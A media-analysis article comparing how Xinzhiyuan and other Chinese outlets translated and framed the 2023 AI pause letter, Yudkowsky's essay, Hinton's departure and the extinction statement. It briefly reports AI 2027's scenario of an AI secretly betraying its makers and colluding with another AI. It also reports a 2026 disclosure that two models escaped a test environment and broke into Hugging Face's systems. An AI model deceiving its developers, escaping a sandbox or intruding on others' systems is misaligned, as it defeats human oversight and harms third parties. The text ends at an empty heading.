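# How Xinzhiyuan covered the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction warnings

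## What Xinzhiyuan is and how it presents foreign AI news

Xinzhiyuan (新智元, "AI Era" in English) is a Chinese news outlet that covers artificial intelligence. It publishes mainly on WeChat, the app that most people in China use to message friends and family, and a good part of its output is foreign news retold in Chinese. In the spring of 2023 the foreign news included several public warnings about where AI was heading, some of which spoke of human extinction. Four events stand out from those months:

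- 29 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's pause letter appears, by the date in DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023).
- 29 March 2023: TIME publishes an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wants large AI training runs halted worldwide.
- 1 May 2023: the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is in the news, as in Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*.
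- 30 May 2023: the extinction statement appears, with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

All four began as English-language news. A Chinese reader who did not follow the American or British press would have learned of them through a translation or summary, and Xinzhiyuan is one of the outlets that produce such summaries as a business.

### The outlet and its articles

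The fullest short account of Xinzhiyuan in English is *The WeChat AI Field Guide* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Yang Jing founded Xinzhiyuan in 2015 while, according to ChinaTalk, working as a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body affiliated with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. ChinaTalk describes the outlet as one of China's earliest and most successful AI-focused media start-ups and says it hosted the first World AI Conference in 2016. The guide does not name the people who run Xinzhiyuan today or explain how the business earns money. It also gives no readership figure, so the number of people a 2023 article might have reached remains unknown.

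ChinaTalk says Xinzhiyuan publishes repackaged stories from Western technology media, accessible explanations of new research, and material for enthusiasts. Recent examples include the team's own trial of an OpenAI coding model and an explanation of the *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Xinzhiyuan does little original reporting. ChinaTalk recommends it for headlines and suggests other outlets for original reporting, such as 36Kr for business news and GeekPark for long features.

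A Xinzhiyuan article about a foreign event usually draws on an English source, so readers can compare the two to see what the editors kept, cut and moved to the top. Those choices make up the framing, meaning what the headline, the opening and the order of facts lead a reader to think the event is about.

Other Chinese outlets do the same work. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, Bit Wise (2024), an anonymous ChinaTalk contributor on Chinese AI policy, wrote that several outlets quickly translate and analyse what figures such as OpenAI head Sam Altman or the AI scientist Stuart Russell say whenever they give an interview. Bit Wise was describing the trade in general, and added that English-speaking audiences seldom show the same interest in Chinese discussion of AI.

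Publishers post these articles on WeChat through official accounts, which anyone can open to reach followers. Ministries, companies, and both state-run and independent media have them, and ChinaTalk compares the system to Substack, the newsletter platform. Followers receive new articles in a feed inside the app and can share them with friends. Large news sites also repost the articles, and these reposts may lack the original's images, comments or date.

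A Xinzhiyuan article from April 2025 gives a fair idea of the format. It has a long headline with an exclamation mark and a byline with the outlet's name but no individual author. The editing credit reads 编辑部 HNZ ("editorial department" followed by what look like initials). The article opens with a summary of the foreign text, then gives the details at length, with graphs from the original and photographs of two of the people who wrote it.

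### The article on AI 2027

The foreign text in that case was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, released in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They expect superhuman AI to change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and they wrote their best guess at how this might happen, period by period. They drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert comments.

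China plays a leading role in the story. The Chinese government centralizes the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent, Chinese intelligence steals a model from the Americans, and a Chinese AI eventually betrays its makers by secretly negotiating with an American one. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills humanity and another in which a small American committee brings AI under control in time.

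Xinzhiyuan published its version on WeChat on 4 April, less than a day after the release. Sina Finance, a large financial news site, carried the article next, followed by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet with a somewhat livelier reputation than the traditional state media. The account below relies on analysts who examined nine Chinese-language items about the forecast that month and compared Xinzhiyuan's article with the original.

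The headline opens with 末日时间表来了, "the doomsday timetable is here". It credits a former OpenAI researcher with a "hardcore" simulation of 76 pages and closes with 2027年ASI接管世界,人类成NPC, "in 2027 ASI takes over the world and humans become NPCs". ASI is artificial superintelligence, and NPCs are non-player characters, the background characters in a video game. The report has 71 pages. The headline also overstates the article, whose timeline has the takeover still incomplete at the end of 2027.

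That timeline has eight entries. In the first, for late 2025, the world's most expensive AI appears, with computing power of 10^27 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations). Artificial general intelligence has arrived by July 2027. In the last, for December 2027, a system called Agent-5 is consolidating its power, and humans have only a few months left to control their own future.

None of the eight mentions China. The list goes from early 2026, when programming becomes automated, straight to late 2026, when AI replaces some jobs. It skips the original's mid-2026 section, in which China recognizes the importance of advanced AI.

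Xinzhiyuan's editors ended the article with experts who consider the forecast neither scientific nor realistic, and quoted Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for AI, and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*. They called some of the forecasters' views extreme, and gave as an example Kokotajlo's belief, a year earlier, that there was a 70 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity. Someone who read only the headline and summary would have learned of the predicted doom and an AI race, but not that experts disputed the forecast or that the race involved a second country.

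The analysts listed several possible reasons why the editors took China out: a cautious author censoring the text in advance, guidance from editors or the publisher, or a direct instruction from the authorities. They thought self-censorship was likely for the cleaned-up Chinese posts as a group, because writers know they can lose an account over the wrong sentence. They were more careful about Xinzhiyuan's article and warned against reading too much into a single case.

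Their other findings don't rule out an instruction to one outlet, but they make ordinary caution the simpler explanation. The forecast's website stayed open in China without a VPN, which fits poorly with an order to suppress its contents. Two days after Xinzhiyuan's article, a blogger on Tencent News did print the mid-2026 entry about China, joking that the country had surely woken up ahead of schedule, so at least one large platform tolerated that entry. The blogger still left out the rest of the rivalry. A post on the programming site Juejin retold the race, the theft and even the passages on Taiwan, labelled as science fiction, but it drew only 24 views.

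Lack of space is a weaker explanation. It can account for cutting a 71-page report to eight lines, but hardly for leaving out every line about one country.

Something similar happened at 36Kr, which ran a much shortened translation of Zilan Qian's ChinaTalk essay on AI companions in the United States and China. By Qian's account, the translation dropped the comparison of American and Chinese regulation and the argument that Beijing's interest in AI boyfriends is related to the low birth rate. It also changed a reference to life inside the "Great Firewall" to the "Great Wall". Qian guessed that some of the changes were political and the rest were made for length. Even Qian could only guess at the motive, and anyone who compares Xinzhiyuan's text with its source faces the same limit.

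The number of Chinese posts that left China out is also weaker evidence than it seems. Several repeated the incorrect figure of 76 pages, which suggests that they copied from one another. The blog Yumiok, for example, got the page count wrong and didn't mention China. If later posts followed one early article, the omissions come from a few decisions, perhaps only one.

None of this proves what Xinzhiyuan did in 2023. The later article came two years afterward, and the most important difference is that *AI 2027* is largely a story about China, which gave a cautious editor an obvious reason to make cuts. The extinction statement is a single sentence that names no country. An outlet could translate all of it without including anything sensitive, so the habit seen in 2025 might not have affected the earlier coverage. The later article is more useful as a guide to what to check in an earlier one,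 including how closely the headline matches the text, what the opening summary leaves out, and how far down the page the critics appear.

### What survives from 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement are still online, as are English-language news reports from the days they appeared. But eight searches in Chinese, none aimed at the TIME essay, found no 2023 article by Xinzhiyuan on any of the four events. This is weak evidence that the articles have disappeared and no evidence that they never existed, because the search index held few pages from mainland China and WeChat articles are hard to find from outside the app.

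The searches returned two reposts of WeChat articles about the pause letter, both on redian.news. Nothing in either repost connects it with Xinzhiyuan, but they show what happens to an article after it leaves WeChat.

The headline of the first, redian.news' *马斯克签署千人联名信*, says that Elon Musk has signed a joint letter with a thousand others, that GPT-4 is too dangerous and that all AI labs must stop research at once. The text below it contains a link to the English letter, four of the letter's questions in Chinese, six lines of policy proposals and the letter's notes in English. The connecting paragraphs are missing, including the one that asks for a pause, so readers can check the headline's version of the demand only by following the link.

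Even less remains of redian.news' *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信,紧急呼吁AI实验室立即暂停研究*. Its headline begins "Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further!" and again presents Musk as leading the thousand signatories. Only the English notes and two unrelated headlines follow, one about paying by palm scan on WeChat and one about a faked AI picture of a "fashion pope". The two headlines are probably links to other articles from the same account. If so, they are the best clue to who published this one.

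Neither copy carries a date or an account name. Both give their source as "qq", Tencent's web domain, which shows only that the article came from a Tencent service. Both also invite the reader to scan a code to follow the account behind the article, but the code was an image and is missing from the copies. Nobody can therefore attribute the wording to an outlet, or tell whether the article came out within hours of the letter or after the first criticism of it. The headlines aren't evidence about Xinzhiyuan, though they are still good evidence that some Chinese accounts led with Musk and the danger of GPT-4.

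Both copies also lack readers' comments, and finding the WeChat originals might not help much. ChinaTalk says the comment function on official accounts is often restricted, and directs people who want discussion to other sites, such as the question-and-answer forum Zhihu. It does not explain who restricts it or by what rules. If an account's operator chooses which comments other readers see, frightened or scornful replies under an article would be hard to interpret without knowing how many others the operator had held back.

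## The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit whose major donors include the Musk Foundation, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's open letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became news a week later. More than 1,100 people had signed it by then, Fortune (2023) reported, and Reuters counted over 1,800 signatures by 31 March.

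### What the signatories asked for

The letter's signatories asked every AI lab to immediately pause training any model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model from data, so a lab that paused it could still run and sell its existing models. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

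During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

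The letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said explicitly that this was not a halt to AI development in general, but "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race" towards ever larger and less predictable models. Developers were meant to keep working on existing systems to make them safer and more accurate, and the letter did not call for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

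The signatories made most of their argument in four questions. Should people let machines flood the information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilization? They said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, but they did not predict that AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky explained in TIME that he refused to sign the letter because he thought the signatories were asking for too little.

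### Musk's name and the missing limits

No 2023 article by Xinzhiyuan on the letter has been found, so its headline, opening and treatment of the critics remain unknown. Several other Chinese versions survive and give some idea of what a Chinese reader could find that spring, though none of their wording is Xinzhiyuan's.

The fullest version is on Ctoutiao, a Chinese business site, which posted the whole letter in Chinese on 30 March 2023, with the English underneath. The headline is 公开信全文:马斯克呼吁暂停大型人工智能实验 ("Full text of the open letter: Musk calls for a pause on large AI experiments"). Below the headline, the editors give the article's earlier title, 马斯克公开信 ("Musk's open letter"). The institute that wrote the letter appears only in the small print after that.

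A version on the cybersecurity site 安全内参 also names Musk first, followed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. China Youth Daily put Musk in the headline of its report, 张渺's *马斯克等全球千名科技人士联名 呼吁暂停更强大的AI开发*, which a Sina account reposted in 2026. But Musk comes third, after Bengio and the AI scientist Stuart Russell, in a Traditional Chinese copy of the letter on *暫停巨型 AI 實驗*, a page on Cofacts, where volunteers check messages that circulate online.

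The order of the names affects how the warning sounds, because Bengio had done some of the research behind these systems and Musk had not. If Xinzhiyuan put Musk first, so did most newsrooms that week, including English-language ones. Fortune led with Musk and Wozniak, and mentioned Bengio only after a co-founder of Pinterest and a co-founder of a cryptocurrency company.

The headlines differ more on what the labs should pause. China Youth Daily's is closest to the letter, with 更强大的AI开发, "the development of more powerful AI". Tsinghua CISS's *【中国论坛热词解码】(第87期)专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023), a vocabulary column from a Tsinghua University research centre, says in its headline that experts are calling for a pause on "AI development" as a whole, although its introduction narrows this to the most advanced systems.

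The redian.news headline that calls GPT-4 too dangerous exaggerates the most. Its phrase for what all labs must do is 暂停研究. Since 暂停 is the ordinary word for "pause", "suspend research" is a closer translation than "stop research". But the headline replaces the training of models above a certain level with "research", omits the six-month limit, and presents GPT-4 as the danger rather than the permitted ceiling. A reader could easily conclude that a thousand experts wanted every AI laboratory to close indefinitely.

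The headline of GeekPark's *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2023) uses a stronger verb, 叫停 ("call a halt to"), and ends with a question mark. In the article, which first ran on 29 March on the official account Founder Park, the editors compare the letter to performance art.

English reports also left out some of the same limits. Reuters mentioned "an urgent pause in research" in its first sentence and gave the GPT-4 threshold in its second, while Fortune called the proposal a six-month "ban". Headline writers cut qualifications in any language, but the omissions were more misleading on redian.news, where no surviving text corrects them.

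### Four phrases in Chinese

Three of the versions contain enough Chinese text to compare with the letter's wording. The English in quotation marks is a literal translation back from the Chinese.

| The letter | Ctoutiao | 安全内参 | redian.news |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-competitive intelligence | 人类竞争情报, "human competitive information" | 能和人类进行某些方面的竞争, "able to compete with humans in some respects" | missing |
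| out-of-control race | 失控的竞赛, "a race out of control" | the same, with 失控 in quotation marks | missing |
| pause | 暂停 | 暂停, and 暂停令 ("suspension order") for the moratorium | 暂停 |
| loss of control of our civilization | 失去文明控制, "losing civilization control" | 失去对人类文明的掌控, "losing our hold on human civilization" | 失控文明, "an out-of-control civilization" |

The oddest entry is 情报, which means intelligence in the sense of gathered information. 竞争情报 is the standard term for information companies gather about their rivals. The right word, 智能, is in the same sentence as part of 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". A quick reader might take the letter's first claim to be about AI systems that hold data on human competitors, but a few lines later the translation clears this up when it correctly says that AI is becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

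A worse mistake comes in the sentence about the scope of the pause. Ctoutiao correctly says that AI development in general would continue, but then describes a step back from the dangerous race 以便 ("in order to") advance towards larger and unpredictable black-box models. In the English letter, the signatories want to step back from the race to those models, but the Chinese version makes reaching them the purpose of stepping back.

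This looks like machine translation that nobody checked closely. The text uses 培训, a word for training staff, where Chinese engineers would write 训练, and it labels the letter's date as a "meeting time". Such errors are not evidence of an intent to frighten or calm readers, but they could leave even someone who read the full text with a garbled version of the letter's central request.

One omission is harder to attribute to software. The letter calls for institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause, "especially to democracy". Ctoutiao's Chinese text leaves out that phrase, though it appears in the English further down the page. A program may have skipped the bracketed phrase, or an editor may have removed it. The account behind the redian.news copy kept it, so at least one publisher on a Tencent service saw no need to remove it.

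安全内参 summarized the letter in its own words. Its Chinese is the clearest of the three versions, but its shifts in meaning are also the most subtle. The letter says that labs are locked in an out-of-control race. The summary instead offers this as its own tentative conclusion, reasoning that if even the makers cannot fully understand or control their systems, AI research has "perhaps" fallen into such a race. It also merges the letter's last two questions, about nonhuman minds and about civilization, into one sequence in which AI becomes smarter and stronger than people and so causes them to lose control of civilization.

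The same writers then ask whether the technology companies' haste might threaten human survival. The letter mentions "profound risks to society and humanity" and minds that might "replace us", but doesn't use the word "survival". The writers answer by citing Sam Altman of OpenAI, who admitted to being somewhat "afraid" of what AI might do to the labour market, elections and the spread of false information. They raise a bigger fear than the one in the letter, but none of the concerns they cite to support it is a threat to survival.

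The translators disagree about who loses control of what in the line about civilization. In the letter, humans lose control of their civilization, presumably to machines. In the redian.news text, civilization runs out of control, which could describe a war or a financial crisis as easily as a takeover by AI.

### Where the critics appeared

The best-known rebuttal came after these first articles. In April, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the pause in an online discussion titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, VentureBeat reported. It would be unfair to call an article from 29 or 30 March one-sided for omitting an event that hadn't happened yet, but leaving it out of a mid-April article would be an editorial choice.

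By 31 March, four AI experts whose work the letter cites had already told Reuters they were concerned about it. The versions on Ctoutiao and 安全内参 mention no opponents.

Sceptical views from Chinese writers reached Chinese readers early, so a Chinese outlet that wanted a dissenting voice did not have to wait for LeCun and Ng. On the day the letter made the news, GeekPark called it the first big public-opinion "farce" of the era before artificial general intelligence, in the summary above its article. The milder introduction to the column from Tsinghua CISS, dated 7 April, warned that the wider technology world would be hard to persuade and that governments were unlikely to move fast. On Cofacts, a volunteer confirmed that the letter was real, marked the message as containing personal perspective and linked to a critical article of 30 March.

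### "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026

Chinese editors had a similar text to handle three years later, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

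The signatories were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder also read the text as a request for the ability to slow development if necessary.

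Three Chinese articles appeared within about twenty minutes of one another on the morning of 29 July, and all three have 刹车, "brake", in the headline. They use it differently:

- 吕倩 (2026), in *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*, wrote for the financial outlet Yicai of a request to set up a "brake" mechanism, which is accurate.
- 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) has employees demanding that AI brake.
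- 闻乐 (2026), in *OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手*, told readers of the AI outlet QbitAI that it was time for AI to step on the brakes.

The text under both of the stronger headlines is more careful. 闻乐 explains further down that the signatories are not trying to halt all AI research and development. The summary on 虎嗅网 says near the top that they want to regulate the pace and are not asking for an immediate pause. It also reports that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day, and that other critics suspected the leading companies of trying to rewrite the rules in their own favour.

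That summary also describes the pause letter as an initiative led by Musk and launched by people from outside the industry. This is only partly right, because Fortune's list of early signatories included the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, although neither ran one of the biggest labs.

"Pacing" has no obvious Chinese equivalent, and the translators of the title chose different words. 闻乐 chose 领航 ("piloting") and 吕倩 chose 掌控 ("having control of"). Fortune's Chinese edition used 调控 ("regulating") in its translation of Nolan's American article, *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* (2026).

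The Chinese edition also changed Wildeford's remark. "They don't want a pause" became 他们并不希望全面叫停AI研发, "they do not want to call a complete halt to AI research and development". This rules out only a complete halt and leaves open whether the signatories might welcome a pause. The text had a named translator and reviewer, and the English original is printed below it, so the change is unlikely to be deliberate. Other changes in the same article have the opposite effect and soften warnings about AI. The researcher David Krueger called it "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that isn't clearly aligned, but the Chinese version has "extremely risky".

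Xinzhiyuan published its own article on the statement on 29 July. An English version uses the word "halt", which would misdescribe what the signatories asked for. However, the Chinese headline has not been found, and the English may be a machine translation. If the editors wrote 叫停 ("call a halt"), they exaggerated, but if they wrote 刹车 ("brake"), as three other outlets did that morning, the error probably came from the translation.

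## Extinction warnings from Yudkowsky, Hinton and the Center for AI Safety

On the day the pause letter became news, Eliezer Yudkowsky went further than the letter, predicting in TIME that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. A month later Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and at the end of May he and several hundred others signed the extinction statement. Searches found no 2023 article by Xinzhiyuan on any of these events, so the Chinese wording below comes from other publishers.

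### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, respected the people who had signed the pause letter and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But he expected that if anyone built an AI far more intelligent than humans under the conditions of the time, everyone on Earth would probably die. In his view, an AI that did not care about people would kill them even without hating them if it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

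Yudkowsky's argument depends on how long safety research takes. More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he estimated that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only "not killing literally everyone". Engineers usually learn from early failures, but he thought nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI. Readers have less reason to accept his conclusion if they expect developers to find and fix the dangerous behaviour in weaker systems first.

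He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

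Yudkowsky took a more conciliatory tone on China. He argued that if the moratorium began in the United States, China would need to see that the aim was to stop a technology that nobody could truly own and that would kill people in both countries, not to gain an advantage.

A Chinese editor could have greatly changed the essay by keeping one of these passages and cutting another. Yudkowsky names no target for the airstrike, but a Chinese reader might well think of China as the country that would stay outside an American-led agreement. He would come across as an American who wants to bomb other countries' computers if the editor kept the airstrike and cut the remark on China, and as someone calling for trust between the two governments if the editor did the reverse.

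Xinzhiyuan's editors left China out of their *AI 2027* timeline two years later, so anyone who finds their article on Yudkowsky's essay should first check whether it includes his remark about China. But they had less reason to cut that remark, because Yudkowsky does not accuse China of anything.

A translator would also have had to choose a word for "rogue". 流氓, used in the Chinese term for "rogue state", makes the data center's owner sound like an outlaw. 违规, "rule-breaking", links the airstrike to a broken agreement, which is closer to the proposal.

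At least one English-language outlet led with the airstrike. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* begins its headline with those words, and its first sentence mentions blowing up data centers but not the international agreement that was supposed to come first. The prediction that everyone would die comes after that. A Chinese editor working from this report might have written an alarming headline about bombing without adding anything to the source.

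Few Chinese readers would have known Yudkowsky's name, so how he was introduced also matters. TIME's editors called him a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and is "widely regarded as a founder of the field". Data Center Dynamics also called him a leading researcher, but added that he had cried all night when OpenAI was founded, and that Sam Altman had credited him with doing more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. Those details may make him easier to dismiss as an eccentric.

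### Hinton's regret and his correction

Cade Metz broke the news of Hinton's departure in *The New York Times* on 1 May. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) traced the current AI industry to technology that Hinton and two graduate students created in 2012. Hinton told Metz that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Metz also wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

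Hinton objected on Twitter the same day. He wrote that Metz had implied he left to criticize Google, but that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google "has acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included the denial near the top on 2 May, so an editor writing about the departure from that day on could easily have included it.

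GeekPark's headline was 「AI 教父」離職谷歌:對畢生工作感到後悔和恐懼, "'AI godfather' leaves Google: feels regret and fear about his life's work". The article survives in Traditional characters on BlockTempo, a Taiwanese site for blockchain news. GeekPark left out the words "a part of him" in both the headline and the opening, where it cites *The New York Times* for the regret and fear.

The fear has some basis in the original, where Hinton told Metz that projecting the last five years of progress into the future was scary. But he was talking about how fast the technology was advancing, while in GeekPark's headline he fears his own life's work. BlockTempo's introduction makes the change even more dramatic, describing a 50-year passion that abruptly turned into fear a month earlier.

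By contrast, TechNews (2023), a Taiwanese technology site, softened Hinton's regret. In its version, he admits that he now feels 有點遺憾, "some regret", about his life's work. GeekPark's word, 後悔, means wishing that one had acted differently, whereas 遺憾 can mean simply that something is a pity. Adding 有點, "a bit", weakens it further.

"A part of him" describes someone with mixed feelings, whose regret may still be strong. TechNews turned this into slight regret and GeekPark turned it into complete regret, so neither version is quite right. 內心有一部分感到後悔 ("part of him inwardly feels regret") would have kept the original meaning.

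GeekPark has Hinton console himself with 一個正常的理由, "a normal reason", which sounds like a fair justification. TechNews kept 藉口, "excuse", so its wording is harsher here, although it was milder on his regret. An editor trying to make Hinton sound calmer or more desperate would probably have changed both phrases in the same direction. The changes look more like choices that each translator made one phrase at a time.

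The strongest wording comes from Hong Kong's unwire.hk (2023), which reports that Hinton said in an interview that he regrets 投身 AI 行業 ("throwing himself into the AI industry") and puts the phrase in quotation marks. But Metz reported that Hinton felt regret about his life's work, most of which he did as an academic. "The AI industry" suggests that he regrets working for a company like Google, which is close to the impression he was trying to correct.

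English-language editors also dropped the qualification. In the headline of Prakash's article for Fortune, Hinton regrets his life's work "because" it can be hard to stop bad actors from misusing it. The headline omits "a part of him" and presents two separate remarks as cause and effect. If a Xinzhiyuan headline leaves out the qualification, the omission could come from an English source as easily as from Xinzhiyuan's editors.

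Chinese readers got an unclear version of the correction. TechNews translated Hinton's reason for leaving and his praise for Google, but left out the sentence disputing Metz's account. That sentence appears only in the English tweet below the translation, so someone who read only the Chinese would not have known that he was correcting anything. unwire.hk also reprinted the tweet in English. Its Chinese summary gives the same reason for the resignation, but attributes it to *The New York Times*, whose account Hinton was disputing.

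The Shanghai daily Wen Hui Bao published a calmer treatment on 12 May, in which 沈 (2023) interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the pause letter, and asked him about 此次辛顿用离职发出的AI警告, "the AI warning that Hinton has issued by resigning". In that question, 沈 mentioned neither regret nor a quarrel with Google, but did treat the resignation itself as the warning, whereas Hinton said he left so that he could speak freely.

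Zeng thought a six-month pause was necessary but too short, and said that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and perhaps more urgent. An established mainland newspaper printed these views under a reporter's name, which makes it less likely that Xinzhiyuan would have had to avoid the subject altogether.

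A month later, Fortune's Chinese edition was using Hinton's own account of why he left Google. In a 3 June article about the extinction statement, which Hinton had just signed, Bove (2023) explained that Hinton had left so that he could talk more openly about the risks of AI, and did not mention any criticism of the company.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organizers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously.

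The English phrase is easy to understand because "from" makes AI the source of the danger. The signatories do not state who would become extinct, but English readers assume it is humanity. A word-for-word Chinese translation loses the "from" and can suggest that something other than humanity would become extinct.

A Chinese blog post for programmers, published when the statement came out, used the phrase 人工智能灭绝的风险, literally "AI extinction's risk". In Chinese, a description goes before the noun it describes, so 人工智能灭绝 describes the risk. 灭绝 ordinarily means "to die out", and with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") directly in front of it, the natural reading is that AI may die out. The sentence therefore reads as a call for the world to protect AI from extinction.

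Few readers probably believed that for long, since pandemics and nuclear war come next in the sentence. The same blogger also states the danger correctly later in the post. The table compares both phrases from the post with two from Bove's article.

| Chinese wording | Literal English | Cause | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能灭绝的风险 (blog post, in the statement itself) | "the risk of AI dying out" | none given | AI |
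| 人工智能具备可能导致人类灭绝的风险 (blog post, further down) | "AI carries a risk of possibly causing human extinction" | AI | humans |
| 人工智能(AI)可能带来灭绝风险 (Bove, photo caption) | "AI may bring a risk of extinction" | AI | none given |
| AI技术潜在的灭世风险 (Bove, on the statement's purpose) | "AI technology's potential world-destroying risk" | AI | the world |

A clear translation needs a verb to show that AI is the cause and a noun to name humans as the victims, as in 人工智能导致人类灭绝的风险, "the risk that AI causes human extinction". This is more explicit than the English, but it cannot mean that AI itself dies out. The caption in Fortune's Chinese edition is closer to the original because it identifies AI as the cause without stating who would die out.

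The term 灭世 ("world-destroying") goes further than the signatories did. They warned of human extinction, which the planet and most of its other species could survive, and the organizers wrote only of "most severe risks". The exaggeration may come from Bove's English text rather than from the translator.

The blog post also changes "alongside" to 同等, "equal". The signatories placed AI on a list of global priorities but did not claim that it was as dangerous as nuclear war. In the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, however, Roose (2023) described a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The post next mentions more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers and the heads of three leading AI companies, as Roose does. The blogger probably adapted Roose's report, including the stronger comparison, either directly or through another Chinese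 article.

### Who signed and who objected

The Center for AI Safety listed Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The blogger began with Altman, "the father of ChatGPT", and described all 350 signatories as 权威 ("authorities"), although many were executives and engineers. Bove also put Altman in the first sentence and named Hinton and Bengio in the next paragraph.

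This order was common outside China too. The Center for AI Safety's press release listed the chief executives ahead of the scientists who wrote the standard textbooks. Putting Altman first has a drawback, however, because readers may question the motives of a company's head more readily than those of a retired professor.

Chinese outlets also had a local angle on the statement, because its signatories included Zeng Yi, whom Wen Hui Bao had interviewed earlier that month, and Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua University. If Xinzhiyuan named either of them, its readers would have had less reason to see the warning as a purely American concern.

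The statement was so short that editors also had to find other material for most of an article. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the signatories did not describe the risks, explain how to reduce them or make anyone responsible for doing so. The blogger filled the rest of the article with fears about jobs, the pause letter and Altman's recent proposal for an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A reader could wrongly conclude that the signatories had raised unemployment or endorsed Altman's plan.

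Bove gave some space to critics. Some experts thought it counterproductive to discuss future extinction while AI was already doing serious damage by spreading false information and bias. Others suspected Altman and his fellow chief executives of talking about extinction to draw attention away from those problems. Chinese readers could find both objections in a mainstream business publication within four days of the statement.

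Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* gave a longer list of present harms, including exploited labour, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. But its introduction described the signatories as proclaiming an "extinction crisis", in quotation marks. They had written of a "risk of extinction", which is much harder to mock as hype than a crisis.

The suspicion about motives is strongest in Altman's case. DW noted that he often called for regulation but threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned rules, then partly retracted the threat. The suspicion is weaker for Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, and for the academics. The complaint about distraction is harder to settle from the text. The signatories did not ask anyone to neglect present harms, but they did not mention them either, and governments have limited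 time for AI.

Charlotte Siegmann, who co-founded the think tank KIRA, told The Decoder that talk of AI ending humanity "can feel like science fiction", but she thought that misuse, competition, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling AI were still reasons to worry. The Decoder also noted that Yann LeCun and his employer, Meta, had not signed. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so presenting the statement as the verdict of AI's founding scientists would have meant leaving out one of the three.

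## How Chinese readers responded

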